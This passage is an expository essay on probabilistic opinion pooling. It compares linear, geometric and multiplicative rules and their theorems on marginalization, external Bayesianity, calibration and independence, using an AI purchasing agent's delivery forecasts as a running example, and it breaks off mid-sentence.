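According to the best-known theorem on linear pooling, if there are more than two possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might turn out), linear pooling rules are the only ones that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to match the sources when they all hold the same opinion. Dietrich and List attribute the result to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). The original versions replaced unanimity preservation with zero preservation, which requires the pool to give zero probability to any event that every source gives zero probability.

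This is a sketch of the proof for the factory's three options. Let x be the list of the sources' probabilities for a customs hold, and y the list for a depot closure. By eventwise independence, the pooled probability of a customs hold is D₁(x) for some function D₁, and the pooled probability of a depot closure is D₂(y) for some function D₂.

1. If all sources hold the same opinion and give a depot closure zero, unanimity preservation gives it zero in the pool. By eventwise independence, it must then get zero whenever every source gives it zero, however much they disagree about the rest.
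2. Now let every source move its probability for a depot closure over to a customs hold. No source has changed its probability for an on-time delivery, so the pooled probability of that stays the same. The two causes must therefore have the same pooled total as before, which means that D₁(x + y) = D₁(x) + D₂(y).
3. Setting x to zero shows that D₁ and D₂ are the same function, D. So D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).
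4. A function with this property that never goes below zero has to be a weighted sum. Doubling every report doubles the result and halving every report halves it, and since the result can't fall when the reports rise, there is no room for a curve in between. The weights can't be negative, and they sum to one because the pool must be certain of an event when every source is.

Step 2 needs a third option whose probability stays fixed while the sources redistribute the remaining probability between the other two, and a question with only "late" and "on time" as answers has no such option. Eventwise independence then holds automatically, because a source's probability for one answer determines its probability for the other. Geometric pooling meets both requirements in this case, so the theorem gives an agent no reason to prefer linear pooling for an isolated yes/no question.

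But yes/no questions often come in connected groups. Suppose the agent asks separately about a customs hold, a depot closure and an on-time delivery, exactly one of which must happen. If it pools each pair of answers geometrically, it gets 0.21, 0.21 and 0.50. Each source's own probabilities add up to one, but the pooled probabilities add up to only 0.93.

An agent has more choice of pooling rule when the questions are logically unrelated. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, consider a group that wants probabilities for a blizzard and for an interest-rate rise, but not for "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise". Any two probabilities for unrelated claims are consistent with each other, so the group can pool each claim with a nonlinear rule. An agent would rarely need probabilities for every combination of claims, since five logically unrelated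 yes/no questions generate more than four billion composite events.

Dropping unanimity preservation also lets in other rules. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, showed that a rule with this property must have the form

P = w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ + (1 − w₁ − … − wₙ)Q

where Q is a fixed set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the reports. An agent could use base rates for Q. If it gives the original reports of 0.30 and 0.80 a weight of 0.4 each and a base rate of 0.20 the remaining 0.2, its credence in a late delivery is 0.48. This pool is stable when options split or merge, though it moves away from the sources even when they agree. Some weights in Genest's formula can be negative. With three options, one permitted rule gives each option half of the probability that a single source put on the other two, which turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45.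 This reverses the source's ranking, so marginalization clearly isn't enough to make a rule sensible.

### One weight per source

An agent with specialist tools would like to trust each one on its own subject, but linear pooling doesn't allow this within a single list of options. Suppose the first source specializes in customs and the second in depots. The agent gives each a weight of 0.9 on its own subject and 0.1 on the other's, and weights them equally on whether the delivery will be on time. The pooled probabilities are 0.37 for a customs hold, 0.37 for a depot closure and 0.50 for an on-time delivery, which add up to 1.24 instead of 1.

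Rescaling brings the total back to one, but it lowers the probability of an on-time delivery to 0.40, even though both sources put it at 0.50. The agent also loses the stability that was the reason for averaging.

A question about Cambridge with two possible readings shows why the weights have to be constant. Each weight is the probability that a reading is the intended one, and that probability is the same whichever event the agent asks about. A specialist's expertise, by contrast, varies from event to event.

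With one weight per source, the agent can't give more weight to the customs specialist's good estimates about customs without also giving more weight to its poor estimates about depots.

It may be better to break up the question. Dietrich and List (2013) propose a "premise-based" approach, in which a group first pools its opinions on basic events and then uses the results to constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them. The purchasing agent could treat a customs hold and a depot closure as two basic events that might both happen. Because they are logically unrelated, it can safely use different weights for each. Suppose it again gets 0.37 for both. If either event would make the delivery late and nothing else would, the probability of lateness is 0.60 if the two are independent, and could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.74 if they aren't. This approach lets the agent use its specialists,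 but it also has to estimate how the events are related, which neither specialist may know.

### The information that averaging leaves out

Eventwise independence is much less attractive for composite events. Dietrich and List see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the sources' probabilities for that combination, when the sources also have opinions about snow and wind separately.

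In an example of Neyman's, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under Bed 1, sees nothing, and gives the beds probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other looks under Bed 2, sees nothing, and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The monster is almost certainly under Bed 3, but linear pooling gives that bed only 49.98%, while geometric pooling gives it about 95%. If the experts began with equal probabilities for the three beds and made their checks independently, multiplicative pooling is exact and gives 99.8%.

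Better weights wouldn't help. If both experts had looked under Bed 1, they would also have given Bed 3 49.98%, and about 50% would then be correct. A rule that uses only the reports on Bed 3 must give the same answer in both situations. The useful information is how each expert divided the remaining probability between Beds 1 and 2, and merging those beds into "somewhere else" discards it.

Geometric pooling lowered the probability of a late delivery from 0.50 to 0.44, and this change may be correct. Each source doubted the other's main explanation. If those doubts came from separate evidence, an on-time delivery is more likely than either source thought.

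Splitting an option changes the geometric pool's result only if the sources disagree about how the option divides. If both sources split lateness between the two causes in the same proportions, its pooled probability stays the same. Multiplicative pooling without a correction for the shared prior can change the result even when the sources agree. If both report 0.25 for each cause of lateness and 0.50 for no lateness, it gives lateness a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.50 when the causes are merged. Dividing out the prior removes this effect, provided the prior also splits lateness in the same proportions.

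Linear pooling, like any rule that preserves unanimity, also can't account for two sources reinforcing each other. Multiplicative pooling can overcorrect for this. Neyman imagines a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip come up heads, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. The right pooled answer is 3/4, but multiplicative pooling gives 4/5, because the two flips are not independent given the result of the next one.

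### Why averages are underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) state in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated whenever more than one of them gets some weight.

Suppose half of all deliveries are late, and two calibrated sources with independent evidence each report either 0.80 or 0.20. Over 1,000 deliveries, both will report 0.80 about 340 times, and about 320 of those deliveries will be late. Averaging their reports gives 0.80 each time, but the correct probability is 0.94.

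The problem doesn't depend on the evidence being independent. A calibrated source that reports p has an expected squared error of p(1−p), which is 0.16 for both 0.80 and 0.20. When the sources disagree, their average is 0.50, which implies an error of 0.25. Across all deliveries, the average forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.131, which is lower than either source's 0.16, but the forecasts imply a higher error of 0.189.

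Disagreement widens the gap between the average's implied error and its actual error. It moves the average toward the middle, which raises the implied error by the typical spread of the reports, and it lowers the actual error by the same amount, as in the theorem about averages that Elkin and Pettigrew present. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that, for any fixed set of weights, the underconfidence is twice the expected disagreement, so averaging avoids it only if the sources never disagree.

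Ranjan and Gneiting recommend recalibrating the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that can move probabilities away from one half. With both of its parameters set to 3, the curve changes 0.80 to 0.94 and 0.20 to 0.06 and leaves 0.50 unchanged, which are the right answers for the two sources above. But the corrected pool is no longer linear, so by the theorem it can't be stable on longer lists. Applying the same curve separately to the pooled probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 from the first example gives 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50, which add up to 0.71 before rounding.

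When there are three or more options and calibrated sources sometimes disagree, a pool made with a stable rule that preserves unanimity will be underconfident unless the agent relies on one source and disregards the others.

For a numerical forecast, such as how many days late a delivery will be, the agent could average the sources' quantiles instead of their probabilities. If one source's median is two days and the other's is six, the pooled median is four. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* finds that, under its assumptions, averaging quantiles is better calibrated than linear pooling but still underconfident.

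### Reasons to average anyway

The results on underconfidence assume calibrated sources, but real sources are often overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that linear pooling tends to spread forecasts out, which helps explain why it works well when the individual forecasts are too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites theoretical and empirical evidence from Hora (2004) that pooling overconfident forecasts can improve calibration.

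Suppose two subagents with independent evidence both say 0.80, but each is right only 65% of the time when it says this. With a prior of 0.5, the correct probability is 0.78. Linear pooling gives 0.80 and multiplicative pooling gives 0.94. Linear pooling comes close partly by luck, because the reports are overconfident but averaging doesn't raise the probability when independent sources agree, and these two errors nearly cancel. If the subagents had used the same evidence, the correct probability would be 0.65, and 0.80 would be much too high.

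An agent that has already corrected its sources can't rely on this advantage. It would change both reports to 0.65 before pooling, so their average would also be 0.65, well below 0.78. Averaging is therefore easier to defend for raw reports from subagents than for reports from a well-calibrated tool.

A stronger argument for averaging is that it limits the damage from a single bad number. In a linear pool, a source with a weight of 0.1 can't move the result by more than 0.1. Suppose nine sources report 0.6 and a tenth reports 0.0001 because of a software fault. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.54 and the geometric pool is 0.36. The multiplicative pool is 0.004.

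This matters especially if the pool will serve as a prior for later evidence, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, interviewed eight experts about the US steel industry to construct such priors. They point out that linear pooling, unlike geometric pooling, keeps every value that any expert considers plausible. But when a source has good grounds for a probability near zero, as in the monster example, the agent should want that probability to have a large effect.

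Averaging is also simple, and Neyman notes that it often outperforms more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit. But he reports that geometric pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data. An equal-weight geometric pool has no more parameters to fit than a plain average, so the risk of overfitting is a reason to avoid complicated weights, not to prefer linear pooling.

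The underconfidence result doesn't apply when the sources describe alternative cases, as in the Cambridge question or a search in which only one retrieved passage is relevant. A source that answers for the wrong Cambridge isn't calibrated on the question the agent asked. In such cases, linear pooling with the right weights is exact, so the agent gets its stability without losing accuracy.

In other cases, the best solution is to combine the sources' evidence rather than their forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan call this the theoretical optimum but say it often isn't feasible, because sources reveal their forecasts and not the information behind them. An AI agent may be better able to do this than a human panel, since it can sometimes collect the documents its subagents used and have one model read them all.

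### When the list of options changes

An agent needs stability most when it revises its options partway through a task. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with the options "late" and "on time", and its two sources give each a probability of 0.5. It then splits "late" into customs holds and depot closures because its insurance covers only one of them. The sources divide their 0.5 for "late" as in the first example. Linear pooling keeps the probability of an on-time delivery at 0.50, but geometric pooling raises it to 0.56, and an agent that monitors this number might cancel the backup courier.

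The same problem arises when different parts of a system use different lists of options. One subagent may use only the probability of a delay to plan production, while another uses the probability of each cause to prepare an insurance claim. If both pool the same reports linearly with the same weights, they will get the same probability of a delay. Geometric pooling may give them different probabilities, and a third program that compares their results could wrongly treat the difference as a real disagreement.

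An agent can avoid many of these problems without linear pooling. It can pool once over the most detailed list of options it expects to need, then get every other probability by addition. All its probabilities will then be consistent with one another, whichever rule it uses. But under rules other than linear pooling, the choice of list affects the answer, and the agent has to start again if it later needs a finer distinction. None of this matters for a single yes/no question that will not change, and the agent can then choose a rule according to how its sources arrived at their numbers.

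An agent often adds an option because it has learned something, such as the news that dockworkers have called a strike. Linear pooling keeps the result stable when the agent rewrites its list of options, but updating each source's probabilities on the news and then averaging them generally gives a different result from averaging first and then updating.

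## Averaging log-odds: stability when new evidence arrives

Suppose the purchasing agent asks only whether the delivery will be late and gets its usual reports, 0.30 from the tool and 0.80 from the subagent. A search then finds a news story about a dock strike, which neither source has taken into account. Stories like this are four times as likely to appear before a late delivery as before a punctual one, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The agent can pass the story to both sources, let them revise their credences, and pool the new numbers, or it can pool the numbers it already has and update the result on the story.

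Updating multiplies the odds by 4, which takes the tool from 0.30 to 0.63 and the subagent from 0.80 to 0.94. With equal weights, the two procedures give:

| Rule | Sources update, then agent pools | Agent pools, then updates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Geometric | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Multiplicative | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Only geometric pooling gives the same answer whether an agent pools its sources' beliefs before or after the update on new evidence. Suppose a backup courier costs 80 and a late delivery costs 100. With linear pooling, the agent could book the courier if it pools first but not if its sources update first, even though the evidence is the same.

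### External Bayesianity

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating every source on shared evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating. Dietrich and List credit the requirement to Madansky, who proposed it in 1964. RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* presents it as an axiom of group rationality, requiring that a group's decisions look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian.

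For a yes/no question, geometric pooling with weights that sum to one gives the same result whether we update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Updating before pooling adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to every source's log-odds, so their weighted average changes by that same amount. Updating after pooling adds the same amount to the average directly.

With more options, let L(k) be the probability of the evidence if option k is true. Updating a source multiplies its probability for each option by L(k) and rescales. Apart from rescaling, the geometric pool of the updated sources is

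[P₁(k)L(k)]^w₁ · … · [Pₙ(k)L(k)]^wₙ = P₁(k)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(k)^wₙ · L(k)^(w₁+…+wₙ)

When the weights sum to one, L(k) appears exactly once, as it does when the agent pools first and then updates.

If the weights don't sum to one, the exponent on L(k) isn't one either, and the pool miscounts new evidence. Multiplicative pooling gives each source a weight of one, so with two sources it counts the strike twice and multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 4. Extremizing also overcounts the strike, but by less. If the agent multiplies the log-odds of the geometric pool by 1.5, it gets a probability of 0.92 when the sources update first and 0.86 when it pools first.

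An agent that keeps good records can correct multiplicative pooling by dividing out the prior that the sources share. Once both sources have read about the strike, that prior has changed, and the agent should divide out the updated one. Here the prior odds rise from 1 to 4, and dividing them out reduces the 0.96 to 0.87. Geometric pooling doesn't need this correction, so it still works when the sources have updated and the agent has no estimate of the likelihood ratio.

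Linear pooling fails because its weights stay fixed. Suppose stories like this precede 40% of late deliveries and 10% of punctual ones. The tool's credence then implies a 0.19 chance of such a story, and the subagent's implies 0.34. Updating the linear pool is equivalent to updating each source and reweighting them in proportion to these chances, from 0.50 each to 0.36 and 0.64. This gives 0.83, whereas updating each source and then averaging with the original weights gives 0.79.

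This shift makes sense if the sources describe alternative cases, as the two readings of the Cambridge question do. Evidence for the claim is then also evidence for the reading that makes the claim more probable, so 0.83 is correct. An agent that averages for this reason should pool before it updates, or revise its weights.

Evidence can also rule out an option. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) points out that removing options from the list doesn't change the ratios between the remaining probabilities in a geometric pool. In the earlier example, one source gave a customs hold, a depot closure and an on-time delivery probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the other gave them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the agent learns that the depot is open, geometric pooling gives a customs hold a probability of 0.29 whether the agent removes the closure before or after pooling. Linear pooling gives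 0.31 if the agent removes the closure first and 0.33 if it pools first. Linear pooling is therefore not stable when evidence rules out an option, although it is stable when options merge.

### Which other rules have the property

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) showed that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling with non-negative weights that sum to one is the only externally Bayesian formula. According to Roche, the main condition is that the pooled probability of an outcome may depend only on the sources' probabilities for that outcome. The condition must allow for rescaling, which also depends on the probabilities of the other outcomes.

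Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, went on to characterize every externally Bayesian formula and to say when the result is proportional to a geometric average. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey that covers continuous quantities such as the length of a delay, describes the full class as having no simple structure. It gives two sets of conditions that single out geometric pooling among externally Bayesian rules:

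- Before rescaling, the pool's value at each point is the same function of the sources' values at that point.
- The function may differ from point to point, but the rule preserves unanimity.

If the function may differ and the rule need not preserve unanimity, the pool can include a fixed extra factor for each possibility. For example, a purchasing agent might double the pooled odds of lateness every December. This rule is still externally Bayesian, but it would turn two reports of 0.80 into 0.89.

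Some less familiar rules also qualify. Dietrich and List note that the weights may depend on the reports, provided two sets of reports get the same weights whenever shared evidence could turn one into the other. For a yes/no question, shared evidence shifts every source's log-odds by the same amount, so the weights can depend on the gaps between them.

The median gives all the weight to the middle source, and shared evidence doesn't change which source is in the middle. With reports of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, the median is 0.60. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to 0.86, whether the sources update before the agent takes the median or the agent updates afterward. If all the sources agree, the median matches their shared report, and with three sources it doesn't depend on how extreme a single outlying report is. But with three or more options, if the agent takes the median for each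 option and rescales the results to sum to 1, the answer can depend on when the update happens.

The claim in *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) that geometric pooling is the only externally Bayesian rule is therefore too strong. The paper does show how the property can help with language models. Huang asked a Gemini model to turn verbal descriptions of a coin into Beta prior distributions for its chance of heads. Each observed head adds one to a Beta distribution's first parameter, and each tail adds one to the second. The model gave Beta(1, 1) for a coin about which nothing was known and Beta(5, 5) for one believed to be fair. The equal-weight geometric pool of Beta distributions averages their parameters, so pooling these two would give Beta(3, 3). After eight heads and two tails, the result is Beta(11, 5) whether the agent pools before or after the flips.

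### When the evidence reaches only some sources

An agent often can't choose when its sources update. One subagent may finish before a search result arrives, while another reads it halfway through its work. A statistical tool with fixed inputs can't use a news story.

Suppose the subagent reads about the strike and moves from 0.80 to 0.94, but the tool stays at 0.30. The geometric pool is then 0.72. The story has raised the pooled odds by a factor of 2 instead of 4, because the subagent has only half of the weight. The agent can multiply the pooled odds by the missing factor of 2, which brings the pool to 0.84. In general, the missing factor is the likelihood ratio raised to the total weight of the sources that haven't seen the evidence.

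To make this correction, the agent needs a record of which sources have seen which documents. External Bayesianity doesn't prevent the agent from counting the same evidence twice if it forgets that its sources have already updated. If both sources have read the story and the agent updates the pool again, it gets 0.95.

Sources may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. If the tool's developers build in a likelihood ratio of 2 for strikes and the subagent uses 4, the update multiplies the geometric pool's odds by the weighted geometric mean of the two, about 2.8. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* uses the term "generalized Bayesianity" for the requirement that, when each source updates on its own likelihoods, the pool must change as if the agent had updated it on a single combined likelihood that doesn't depend on the sources' credences. Geometric and multiplicative pooling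 both satisfy this requirement.

Partial credit is wrong if the agent wants to use everything its sources have found. The subagent's story is real evidence even if the tool never sees it, so it should raise the odds by the full factor of 4. Under what Dietrich and List call individualwise Bayesianity, updating one source on private evidence and then pooling should give the same result as pooling and then updating on that evidence. They prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy this requirement. In the example, multiplicative pooling gives 0.87 whether the subagent updates before pooling or the agent updates the pool afterward.

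No rule for two or more sources can be both externally and individualwise Bayesian. Suppose two sources each raise their odds by a factor of 4. External Bayesianity requires the pooled odds to rise by a factor of 4, and individualwise Bayesianity requires a factor of 16. The first is right if the sources saw the same evidence, and the second if they found independent evidence. Their reports are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the reports can't distinguish the two cases.

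The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley objected that a pool need not behave like one person's belief. The objection is reasonable for a committee, whose members keep their own opinions after agreeing on a joint figure. It is weaker for an AI agent, because the pool becomes the agent's own credence, which should depend on what the agent knows and not on whether it pooled the advice before or after updating on new evidence. But this requirement applies to the agent's whole procedure, so an agent that uses corrected multiplicative pooling and keeps track of shared evidence also meets it.

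A pooling rule can be externally Bayesian and still give different results depending on the order in which an agent consults its sources. Suppose the agent starts at 0.50 and, after each report, averages the new log-odds equally with its current ones. It ends at 0.62 if it hears from the tool first and at 0.48 if it hears from the subagent first, because the latest report always gets half the weight. Pettigrew and Weisberg favour multiplicative pooling partly for this reason. They show that if the agent's revised credence carries over to its opinions on related matters, multiplicative pooling is the only standard rule under which the order makes no difference. For a single question, the agent can avoid the problem by storing the original reports and pooling them all at once.

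### The clash with marginalization

An agent might want a rule that is stable both when its options change and when evidence arrives. Geometric pooling meets both requirements for a yes/no question, because there are no options to merge. For questions with three or more possible answers, the only rules that meet both are those that copy a single source.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* proves this for continuous quantities. A rule that is externally Bayesian and satisfies eventwise independence (equivalently, marginalization) must always return the same source's opinion. The proof requires external Bayesianity only for sources that rule nothing out. It doesn't assume that the rule preserves unanimity or treats all events alike.

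With three or more options, only linear pooling satisfies both marginalization and unanimity preservation. Updating a linear pool shifts its weights toward the sources that gave the evidence a higher probability. So unless one source has all the weight, no fixed set of weights gives the same result whether we pool before or after updating, for all reports and all evidence.

The survey notes that satisfying many axioms doesn't make a rule useful. A rule that always copies one source satisfies ten of the survey's twelve axioms, more than any other rule the survey considers.

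An agent can choose a pooling rule based on what is likely to change during its task. If it settles its list of options at the start and then spends hours gathering evidence, it has more reason to use geometric pooling. Linear pooling is better suited to a system whose parts use different lists of options and must agree on the totals, but such a system has to set the point at which new evidence enters.

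### Scoring rules and closeness to the sources

Besides the axioms, there is an argument for averaging log-odds based on how forecasts are scored. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) match each pooling rule to a measure of accuracy. They start from the difference between a forecaster's scores under the two possible outcomes. Under the log score, a forecaster who reports a probability p that the delivery will be late gets ln p if it is late and ln(1−p) if it is on time, so the difference is the log-odds of p. Under the Brier score, the difference is a linear function of p.

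Their method chooses the pool whose difference equals the weighted average of the sources' differences. This means averaging the log-odds (geometric pooling) for the log score and averaging the probabilities (linear pooling) for the Brier score.

They justify this with a guarantee. Suppose an agent earns the log score for its forecast and pays each source its own log score multiplied by its weight. The geometric pool maximizes the agent's profit in the worst case, and the profit is the same whatever happens. For reports of 0.30 and 0.80:

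| Pool | Gain in log score if late | Gain if on time | Reduction in Brier score if late | Reduction if on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.116 | 0.185 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Geometric | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.155 | 0.087 |

All the figures are improvements over the sources' average score. Each pool has the best worst case under its own score.

Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of score as a judgment about which differences between forecasts matter. The log score treats 0.01 and 0.001 as very different, while the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. An agent that monitors for rare but serious failures therefore has a reason to use the log score, and so to average log-odds. But the guarantee, like the earlier theorem about plain averages, compares the pool only with a source chosen at random.

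The second justification uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(Q‖P) = sum over options of Q(k) × ln[Q(k)/P(k)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P) is the expected loss in log score from reporting P when the true probabilities are Q. It isn't symmetric, and *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* shows that its two directions lead to different pools. The geometric pool minimizes the weighted average of D(pool‖source), and the linear pool minimizes the weighted average of D(source‖pool).

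The two directions differ in whether the pool or one of the sources is assumed to be right. Geometric pooling gives the compromise that, if correct, would make the sources least wrong on average. Linear pooling does best if one source is exactly right and each source's weight is the probability that it is the right one, as in the Cambridge question. For 0.30 and 0.80, the choice of direction makes little difference. The average of D(pool‖source) is 0.1461 for the geometric pool and 0.1467 for the linear pool.

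The directions differ much more when a source gives an option zero probability. D(pool‖source) is infinite if the pool gives that option a positive probability, so the geometric pool has to give it zero too. D(source‖pool) is infinite if the pool gives zero to an option that the source doesn't, so the linear pool gives a positive probability to every option that has one from any source with positive weight.

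### Reports of zero and one

In geometric pooling, if any source reports a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero, and later evidence can't raise it. This is true even if the source's weight is only 0.01, which gives a dishonest source a lot of power.

A probability close to zero has a similar but weaker effect. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) pool reports of 0.001 and 0.50 with equal weights and get about 0.03, compared with 0.25 for linear pooling. They consider the lower figure sensible if the sources are calibrated, because a calibrated source needs strong evidence to report 0.001, while a report of 0.50 provides no evidence either way. They also show that without calibration, one confident mistake can cause a loss in log score that the forecaster never recovers, whatever its initial weights.

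When one source reports a probability of 0 and another reports 1, the geometric pool is undefined. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the agent would be adding positive and negative infinity in log-odds.

Programmers often avoid these failures by setting a floor and a ceiling, such as 0.01 and 0.99. The choice of floor can determine the answer: when the tool's 0 is pooled with 0.80 at equal weight, a floor of 0.01 gives 0.17 and a floor of 0.0001 gives 0.02. An agent with enough logs should instead replace the tool's 0 with the fraction of the claims it rated 0 that turned out true. When a 0 is paired with a 1, symmetric limits always give 0.50, which hides that at least one source is wrong. The agent would do better to check whether both sources looked at the same shipment.

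The veto can also be an advantage, because if a source has truly ruled something out, a pool that still treats it as possible throws that information away. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, acknowledge that theorists usually see the veto as a major defect, and they cite Lindley's "Cromwell's rule", which says that no probability should be zero when there are finitely many possibilities.

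### When geometric pooling matches a full Bayesian update

Baccelli and Stewart describe conditions under which geometric pooling gives the same result as supra-Bayesian pooling, in which the agent treats the reports as data and updates its own prior on them. Their main setting has four assumptions:

- All sources start from the same prior, which gives every possibility some probability.
- Each source learns a fact that rules out some possibilities and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.
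- The fact is true, so no source ever rules out what actually happened.
- Everyone knows what each source might have learned, though not what it did learn.

Suppose the purchasing agent's two subagents both start with probabilities of 0.1 for a customs hold, 0.2 for a depot closure, 0.1 for a truck breakdown and 0.6 for an on-time delivery. One subagent learns that customs has cleared the parts, and the other learns that the truck is in working order. Each removes one option and rescales:

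| | Customs hold | Depot closure | Breakdown | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Second subagent | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Full Bayesian update | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Linear | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Multiplicative, uncorrected | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Geometric pooling is exact because each source's probabilities are still proportional to the shared prior wherever they are above zero. With weights that sum to one, the pool counts that prior exactly once and gives zero probability to anything a source has ruled out. The result doesn't depend on how the agent divides the weights, as long as every weight is positive. Multiplicative pooling without its correction counts the prior twice, which raises the probability of an already likely on-time delivery to 0.90.

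Baccelli and Stewart say that matching the Bayesian result in these circumstances is a low bar. They show that, under their assumptions, geometric pooling is the only rule that meets it. They also show that linear pooling meets it only in trivial cases where the two rules coincide. They compare the setting to scientists who start from a common hypothesis, divide the experiments among themselves and share the results. An agent comes close to this if it starts several copies of one model with the same background information and asks each to check a different possible cause.

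The match depends on the sources reporting on the detailed list. If the two subagents in the example report only on whether the delivery will be on time, both give 0.67. The geometric pool is then also 0.67, because the reports don't show that the subagents ruled out different causes.

This stability also depends on evidence that rules options out completely. If a source's evidence only makes an option less likely, geometric pooling gives that evidence only part of its proper strength. According to Roche, weights that sum to one amount to assuming that the sources are as redundant as possible, which tends to make the result too cautious. Roche describes weights of one each as assuming independence, which can make the result overconfident. Roche suggests weights that sum to one as a default for an agent that knows nothing about how its sources overlap, and fitting the weights to data where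 feasible.

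## Keeping independent questions independent

An agent often has to combine its answers to several questions. Suppose the factory orders the same part from two suppliers, so the production line stops only if both consignments are late. The statistical tool gives each consignment a 0.5 chance of being late, and the subagent gives each a 0.9 chance. Both sources treat the delays as independent, so the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. This makes the probability of a stoppage 0.25 according to the tool and 0.81 according to the subagent.

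With equal weights, linear pooling gives each delay a probability of 0.70 and a stoppage a probability of 0.53. But if the delays are independent, the probability of a stoppage should be 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. This difference can change the agent's decision. If hiring a standby machine costs 50 and a stoppage costs 100, the agent will hire the machine if it averages the sources' probabilities for a stoppage, but not if it averages their probabilities for each delay and multiplies the two averages.

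A pooling rule has the property of independence preservation if any two events that every source treats as independent stay independent in the pool.

### Why averaging creates a correlation

Suppose one source has weight w and gives the two events probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the other has weight 1−w and gives them q₁ and q₂. If both treat the events as independent, then in the linear pool

probability of both − product of the separate probabilities = w(1−w)(p₁−q₁)(p₂−q₂)

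In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. It disappears only if one source has all the weight or the sources agree about at least one of the events. Elkin and Pettigrew present this condition as a theorem and credit it to Robert Laddaga and to Lehrer and Wagner's *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (1983).

The correlation comes from uncertainty about which source to believe. A late first consignment counts in favour of the subagent, which assigned a higher probability to a delay than the tool did. Updating the pool shifts the weights from 0.50 each to 0.64 for the subagent and 0.36 for the tool, and the probability of a second delay rises from 0.70 to 0.76.

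This correlation is sometimes right. Suppose the subagent has read that carriers are short of drivers, and the tool's data show no shortage. Each source treats the delays as independent given its own view of the shortage, but the agent doesn't know which view is correct. A first delay is evidence of a shortage, so it should make the agent consider a second more likely. But suppose the subagent expects one consignment to be late because of a missing customs form and the other because of a broken truck. A first delay is then little evidence of a second, and the correlation is an error.

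### Geometric pooling with four and five possibilities

Geometric and multiplicative pooling both keep the two delays independent:

| Rule | Each consignment late | Both late | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Geometric | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Multiplicative | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

There are four possibilities: both consignments are late, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Each source's probability for a possibility is the product of one factor for the first consignment and one for the second. Geometric pooling takes roots of these probabilities and multiplies them, which keeps the two consignments' factors separate, so the pooled probability is also a product of one factor for each. Pennock and Wellman (1999) note in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* that geometric pooling always preserves independence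 when the model contains only two events.

Pooling can fail to preserve independence when there is a fifth possibility. Suppose both sources now give each consignment a 0.5 chance of being late, and still treat the delays as independent. The agent also wants to know whether two late consignments would arrive on the same day, because it would then need extra staff to unload them. One source splits its 0.25 for "both late" into 0.20 for the same day and 0.05 for different days. The other gives 0.05 to the same day and 0.20 to different days.

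In the geometric pool, each of these two options gets the square root of 0.20 × 0.05, which is 0.10. The other three possibilities keep 0.25 each, so the total before rescaling is 0.95. After rescaling, the probability that both consignments are late is 0.20/0.95, or 0.211. The probability that each one is late is 0.45/0.95, or 0.474, and the product of these two probabilities is 0.224. The delays are no longer independent, even though the sources disagree only about the unloading. Multiplicative pooling widens the gap, giving a probability of 0.096 that both are late and a product of 0.158. Linear pooling gives 0.25 for both the joint probability and the product, because the sources agree about each delay.

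The agent can avoid the problem here by pooling the four original possibilities before splitting "both late". Pennock and Wellman describe a more general version of the failure. If all sources agree that two independent events both influence a third, geometric pooling will usually make the first two events dependent.

### The impossibility results

Lehrer and Wagner prove that a rule must always copy the same single source if it meets all of these conditions:

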